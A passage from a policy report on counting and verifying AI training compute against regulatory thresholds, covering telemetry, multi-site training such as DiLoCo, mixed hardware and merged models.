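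This is sensible for a very large company cluster, but a public centre can easily provide more detail. For the 70-billion-parameter Apertus 1.5 model, a table with one line per job segment would have 130 lines. Averages are also risky if they cover different periods, as the speed and duration do in the Apertus 1.0 example. Regulators should ask for the chips used, duration and tokens processed in each job, and a note of any steps the developers later discarded.

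As a separate check, Erben and colleagues suggest working out the hardware hours from the electricity consumed during training and comparing the result with the developer's figures. This works only if the centre measures the electricity. Xu and colleagues calculated their figure of 1.1 gigawatt-hours by multiplying 2 million chip-hours by an assumed 560 watts, so it can't be used to check the chip-hours.

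Even if a run's energy use were measured, the speed of its chips would still be uncertain. Chips on Alps ran at anywhere from 166 to 325 teraFLOP/s in different phases of training the larger Apertus 1.5 model. If they drew similar power throughout, a compute estimate based on energy could be wrong by a factor of two.

Counters on the chips would be better evidence. Ansari notes that the H100 already has counters for floating-point operations, though they were meant for debugging and have no protection against tampering. CSCS is developing a tool that runs alongside a user's program and scores how fully the program uses the chips. The tool is meant to help researchers find inefficient code, but a similar one could give inspectors a utilisation figure that doesn't come from the developer.

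Another option is to ask the owner of the hardware. Erben and colleagues propose comparing developers' reports with cloud providers' records, but say this is less useful when the provider and the developer are closely connected. Public centres can have close connections with developers too. CSCS engineers helped tune the Apertus training and are among the contributors to Apertus 1.5, so CSCS would not be a fully independent source.

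### Telling training from simulation by telemetry

An inspector who isn't told what a job was might try to infer it from the hardware's behaviour. Ansari cites work in which classifiers identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using data from MIT's SuperCloud system. The classifiers relied on power consumption, network traffic, memory traffic and how busy the processors were. Nobody has systematically tested them against users who disguise their work.

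A classifier with 95% accuracy also flags training jobs less reliably on a machine where training is rare. Suppose a centre runs 10,000 jobs a month and 100 of them are AI training. A classifier that gets 5% of each kind wrong would flag 95 training jobs and 495 others, so about five out of six flagged jobs would not be training.

Another proposed signal is the share of a program's instructions that multiply two numbers and add a third. The share is high in AI training, but it is also high in simulations built on matrix multiplication, such as the electron calculations on Aurora and Frontier described earlier.

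Power consumption is an even weaker signal. Ansari says it cannot distinguish AI training from climate or molecular simulation without other signals, and that no published study gives a false alarm rate. Small runs may not be visible. Training the language model BLOOM on Jean Zay used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. A machine like El Capitan draws about 30 megawatts at full load, 200 times as much.

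At an open centre, the accounts are a better place to start than telemetry. A project needs millions of node-hours to reach 10^25 FLOP, and only a handful of projects a year get close to that. The centre has their proposals on file, so an inspector can examine each one. Telemetry is then useful mainly for checking whether a large project did what it proposed.

Outsiders can't measure training compute this way on a classified machine such as El Capitan. It moved to a classified network in 2025, and Livermore doesn't publish its job records, so outsiders can calculate only how much compute it could have supplied. No public evidence suggests that anyone has used it to train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, but such a run would take only a week or two and could leave no public trace.

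## Adding up training done at several sites

A computing centre's records cover only its own machines, but several centres can train one model together. The EU and Californian thresholds apply to the model, so operations from every site count toward a single total. A rule about computing clusters instead applies to each building separately.

### Counting by model and by cluster

Suppose three public centres share the training of a language model and each performs 4 × 10^24 operations. At 35% utilisation, each share would take about nine days on all of Frontier, six on all of JUPITER and twelve on all of Alps. Each site performs less than half of the EU threshold of 10^25 operations, but the model's total is 1.2 × 10^25, so EU law presumes that the model poses systemic risk.

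The AI Act's threshold, which the European Commission quotes in its guidelines, is for the "cumulative amount of computation used for" training the model. California counts the original training run and later modifications. Neither wording depends on where the computers are or who owns them.

The revoked Executive Order 14110 also had a threshold for models, and a separate rule for computing clusters. The cluster rule covered machines in one data centre, joined by a fast network, with a combined speed above 10^20 operations per second. Erben and colleagues note that companies had to report the existence and location of such clusters. The rule would treat Frontier, JUPITER and Alps separately, and each has less than a quarter of the required speed in BF16.

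The two kinds of rule suit different purposes. The owner of a building knows what hardware is in it, and a regulator can ask about it before anyone trains anything. But the regulator learns nothing about any particular model this way. A treaty that limits the speed of machines would have to state whether machines at different sites count as one when they work on the same model.

### How several sites train one model

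In ordinary synchronous training, groups of chips hold identical copies of the model and process different parts of each batch. After every step they average their gradients, the numbers used to adjust each parameter, which keeps the copies identical. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the gradients fill 140 gigabytes in BF16. A link of 100 gigabits per second carries 12.5 gigabytes per second, so sending the gradients once takes about 11 seconds.

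That is slow compared with the training itself. The first Apertus model of this size took just under six seconds per step on 4,096 chips. Two sites running at that speed and joined by such a link would spend more time exchanging gradients than calculating them.

Companies with better networks can still train this way. Google's 2023 technical report on its Gemini models describes synchronous training across several data centres. *CrossPipe* (2025) argues that training's demand for power and infrastructure is growing faster than chips are improving, and that several smaller sites may be more practical than one enormous one. It recommends pipeline parallelism between data centres, which places different layers of the model at different sites.

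Low-communication methods reduce the number of exchanges instead. The best known is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", which Arthur Douillard and colleagues published in 2023. It works in rounds:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own data for a fixed number of steps, H, without contacting the others.
3. Each site sends a coordinator the difference between its new parameters and the ones it started with.
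4. The coordinator averages the differences, updates the shared model and sends it back.

With H = 100, each site in the 70-billion-parameter example would train for nearly ten minutes, then spend about 22 seconds sending its changes and receiving the new model. Communication would take less than 4% of the time.

The copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, and averaging them gives a worse model than training a single one on all the data. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) describes this as a drawback of the method, but also cites research in which DiLoCo matched or beat ordinary training for the same compute.

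None of this changes how the operations are counted. Averaging the parameters from three sites takes less than 10^12 operations, while 100 training steps at one site take about 7 × 10^20.

### Experiments linking scientific centres

Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC*, trained one language model on three supercomputers up to 7,400 kilometres apart: Snellius in the Netherlands, LUMI in Finland and Frontier. They did this because public centres, including Europe's 19 "AI Factories", award computing time separately, and each allocation comes with its own hardware, queue and expiry date.

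The model had only 0.6 billion parameters, and its training took about 1.5 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a five-hundred-thousandth of the EU threshold. The three-site run ended with a perplexity of 34.7, compared with 28.2 for a single-site run. (Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, so lower is better.) By the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, a single-site run could have reached 34.7 with less than half the data. This conversion is rough, and the run was not a clean test of three-way training because Snellius did the last part alone. But the result suggests that the operations in the three-site run contributed much less than the same number at one site would have, even though the law would count them equally.

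Training at several sites was also slow. A run on LUMI and Snellius took 19 hours and 48 minutes, while the single-site run on Snellius took 5 hours and 41 minutes. The two-site run exchanged parameters every 100 steps. In a separate test with two groups of chips, both on LUMI, longer intervals greatly reduced the share of time lost to communication and saving checkpoints:

| Steps between exchanges | Training (seconds) | Overhead (seconds) | Overhead share |
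|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 236 | 112 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 1,774 | 107 | 5.7% |
| 2,000 | 3,602 | 116 | 3.1% |

The overhead per exchange hardly changes because it depends on the size of the model. Communication took about 95 seconds of it, although the model was only 1.4 gigabytes and a 100-gigabit link could carry that in about a tenth of a second. Software and ordinary network connections account for the rest of the 95 seconds. If the time grew in proportion to model size, an exchange for a 70-billion-parameter model would take more than two and a half hours on this system. The link would allow the 22 seconds in the earlier example, but nobody has shown that research centres can achieve it.

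*Scalable Cross-Facility Federated Learning for Scientific Foundation Models on Multiple Supercomputers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment, which fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 7B on chemistry problems using four American machines (Aurora, Frontier, Perlmutter and Polaris). The team reserved 64 nodes on each machine for the same period and combined the results eight times, after rounds of about 40 minutes each. The combined model did better on the full set of problems than any site's own version.

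The reported total of more than 1,700 GPUs counts each half of an Aurora or Frontier chip separately. There were about 1,150 whole chips. Even at peak speed throughout, they would have performed only about 1.1 × 10^22 operations in eight rounds.

The sites contributed very unequal amounts. In a speed test with 64 nodes per machine, Aurora processed about 2,100 samples per second, Frontier about 1,000, and Polaris about 250. Perlmutter processed about 250 with its 40-gigabyte chips but 1,200 with its 80-gigabyte ones, because chips with less memory have to exchange data more often. Dividing the total equally among the four sites because they supplied equal numbers of nodes would therefore give badly wrong shares.

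*From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) describes the third project, in which Sandia, Livermore and Los Alamos national laboratories jointly continued the training of Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. The training data were scientific papers, divided evenly among the laboratories. The laboratories then moved the system to larger classified machines, including El Capitan, and used it to train models on proprietary data. They have not published how much compute those models took. A future model's total could therefore include operations from El Capitan that outsiders can't check.

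The three-site run and the chemistry experiment both used far less compute than the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. So did INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that the company Prime Intellect trained across several countries in 2024. Training it on a trillion tokens took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP.

Getting time on several machines at once is another obstacle. Kotevska and colleagues say that queue times at different centres vary unpredictably and can be longer than the training itself. Palanciyan and colleagues conclude that multi-site training is useful for combining allocations from different sites but not yet competitive with training at one site.

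### Adding up different hardware

Sites often have different chips, which complicates the hardware formula (chips × time × peak speed × utilisation). Suppose one site has 10,000 chips with a peak of 383 teraFLOP/s and 35% utilisation, and another has 4,000 chips with a peak of 989 teraFLOP/s and 45% utilisation. Calculating each site separately gives the exact speed:

- First site: 10,000 × 383 × 10^12 × 0.35 = 1.34 × 10^18 FLOP/s
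- Second site: 4,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.45 = 1.78 × 10^18 FLOP/s
- Both sites: 3.12 × 10^18 FLOP/s

The European Commission's guidelines suggest a shortcut for mixed hardware, which is to average the peak speeds, weighted by the number of chips. That gives 556 teraFLOP/s. If the developer averages utilisation in the same way, it comes to 37.9%, and the formula gives

14,000 × 556 × 10^12 × 0.379 ≈ 2.95 × 10^18 FLOP/s

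This is 5.5% too low because the faster chips in this example are also better used, and averaging speed and utilisation separately ignores this. If the utilisation figures were swapped, the shortcut would be 5.6% too high. The guidelines don't specify how to weight utilisation. Weighting it by each site's total peak speed instead of its number of chips would give an average of 40.1% and the exact answer.

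An error of 5.5% is well within the 30% that the guidelines allow, but it can matter more when the sites train for different lengths of time. Suppose the first site trains for 60 days and the second joins for only the first 21.

| Method | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Each site separately, then added | 1.02 × 10^25 |
| Each period separately, with averages across sites | 9.9 × 10^24 |
| All 14,000 chips for 60 days, with averages across sites | 1.53 × 10^25 |

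The guidelines already call for developers to split the calculation into periods when the number of chips changes. They should also call for a split by site or by type of chip. This takes no extra data, because developers already need the figures for each site to work out the averages.

Utilisation also has to account for the time a site spends waiting for the others. In one test by Palanciyan and colleagues, the faster site finished its share early and was idle for 75% of the round. If an inspector applied the speed measured while that site was training to the whole round, the estimate of its compute would be four times too high. Giving the faster site more work per step cut the idle time to 8%.

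### Training at one site after another

Sites can also take turns. One centre trains a model on the first ten trillion tokens, and another loads the saved parameters and continues with the next five trillion. The total training compute is the sum of what the two sites used, as if they had worked at the same time.

The European Commission's guidelines support adding up training done at several sites. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of its main pre-training run as part of that model's life. If a developer starts from existing parameters, the compute that produced them also counts toward the new model's cumulative total.

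Counting is more complicated when the second organisation is independent of the first. Suppose a university trains a model with 7 × 10^24 FLOP, and a company continues the training elsewhere with another 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The company has added more than a third of the original compute, so the Commission would normally regard it as the provider of the modified model. The combined total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the threshold, although neither organisation reached it alone. Erben and colleagues recommend notifying in such cases as soon as it is reasonably certain that the combined total will exceed the threshold.

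This requires the second organisation to know how much compute the first one used. If it can neither find out nor estimate the amount, the guidelines replace the one-third test with a fixed threshold of a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 FLOP otherwise. This determines whether the second organisation counts as a provider, but the model's total training compute remains unknown.

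### Merged models

Developers can also combine models after training them separately. The simplest method is to average their parameters. Another is to make each model an expert in a mixture-of-experts model.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a combined model's training compute includes the compute used to train every model whose parameters go into it. Combining ten separately trained models of 10^25 FLOP each would therefore count as 10^26 FLOP.

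Erben and colleagues count compute differently depending on how the models are combined. When a developer averages the models' parameters, they add up the compute but count any shared starting point only once. For a mixture of experts built from existing models, they use only the largest constituent's total, so the same ten models would count as 10^25. If the models stay separate and software only chooses which one answers, they don't add up the compute.

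| Combination | Commission guidelines | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ten separate models of 10^25, parameters averaged | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Ten separate models of 10^25, joined as a mixture of experts | 10^26 | 10^25 |
| One base model of 9 × 10^24, ten versions with 10^24 more each, parameters averaged | 1.9 × 10^25, if the base counts once | 1.9 × 10^25 |

They argue for the maximum rule on the grounds that joining existing models mostly uses abilities the models already have, so ten models trained with 10^25 FLOP each are unlikely to be as capable together as one trained with 10^26. This is a reasonable judgement about capability, but it applies equally to averaging parameters, where they use the sum even though they accept that it overstates the gain. They also add up the compute when a developer joins separately trained models for text and images. They describe the maximum rule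 as a practical default that regulators may have to reconsider.

The Commission's sum is a more defensible count because it includes every operation that shaped the final parameters. If the sum overstates a model's capability, the provider can contest the presumption of systemic risk. California's law is harder to apply to merged models because it refers to "the original training run" as if there were only one.

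In low-communication training, it is essential to count the compute behind a shared base only once. A DiLoCo run repeatedly merges the sites' copies of the model, and at each merge the copies have nearly all their training history in common. With three sites, adding up the full history of every copy would triple the earlier total at each merge. The correct method adds only the compute each site has used since the previous merge.

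### Who holds the full count

The European Commission would usually treat a consortium's coordinator as the provider, though in some cases the consortium itself may be the provider. The provider has to estimate total training compute before the main training run starts and, if the estimate is below the threshold, keep monitoring compute after that. The coordinator therefore needs compute figures from every centre.

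No centre can add up training done at several sites on its own, because each has records only of its own jobs. Ansari describes the same gap for commercial cloud companies, whose billing data doesn't total usage across providers. A coordinator would also find the hardware formula hard to use without the centres' help, because the formula needs measurements from machines the coordinator doesn't control.

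Training software can record the information needed to count compute as a by-product of coordinating the sites. The system that Palanciyan and colleagues built divides the training data into blocks and assigns them to sites that are free. Each site reports back when it finishes a block, and if a site crashes, the system gives its unfinished blocks to another. For a 23.8-hour run across three sites, the coordinator's ledger shows which site processed which blocks. Each block has about 2.1 million tokens, so the usual formula of six operations per parameter per token gives the compute used on each block.

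| Site | Blocks completed | Share | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 1,181 | 57.8% | 8.9 × 10^18 |
| LUMI | 649 | 31.7% | 4.9 × 10^18 |
| Snellius | 215 | 10.5% | 1.6 × 10^18 |
| Total | 2,045 | 100% | 1.5 × 10^19 |

The sites lost another 25 borrowed blocks when jobs ended or crashed. Operations performed on those blocks would appear in a centre's job records but not in the ledger. The coordinator also rejects contributions that a site calculated from an outdated copy of the model. Totals from job records should therefore be somewhat higher than the ledger's, and a large difference would be worth investigating.

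These shares depended on how fast each site worked and when it was available, and nobody assigned them in advance. In simulations of a longer run on LUMI and Snellius, LUMI's share of 100 billion tokens was 30% with no queues, 61% when Snellius was busy for 40 hours, and zero when LUMI was busy instead. The total training compute was about 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP in all three cases. A coordinator can therefore forecast the total from the model's size and the planned amount of data, even if no centre can forecast its own share.

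Sites can share the count without sharing their data. In the project involving El Capitan, the laboratories exchange only model parameters. The number of tokens is far less sensitive than the text, and the coordinator in the three-site experiment already needs it to weight each site's contribution.

The ledger comes from the developers' own software, so an inspector would still want to compare it with each centre's job records. A consortium agreement should name one body to keep the full count and require every centre to report the tokens processed, chip-hours and chip type for each job to that body. The agreement should also cover later changes to each centre's planned compute. If three centres each plan 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the total is 9 × 10^24, and an increase of half at one centre would take the model over the EU threshold.
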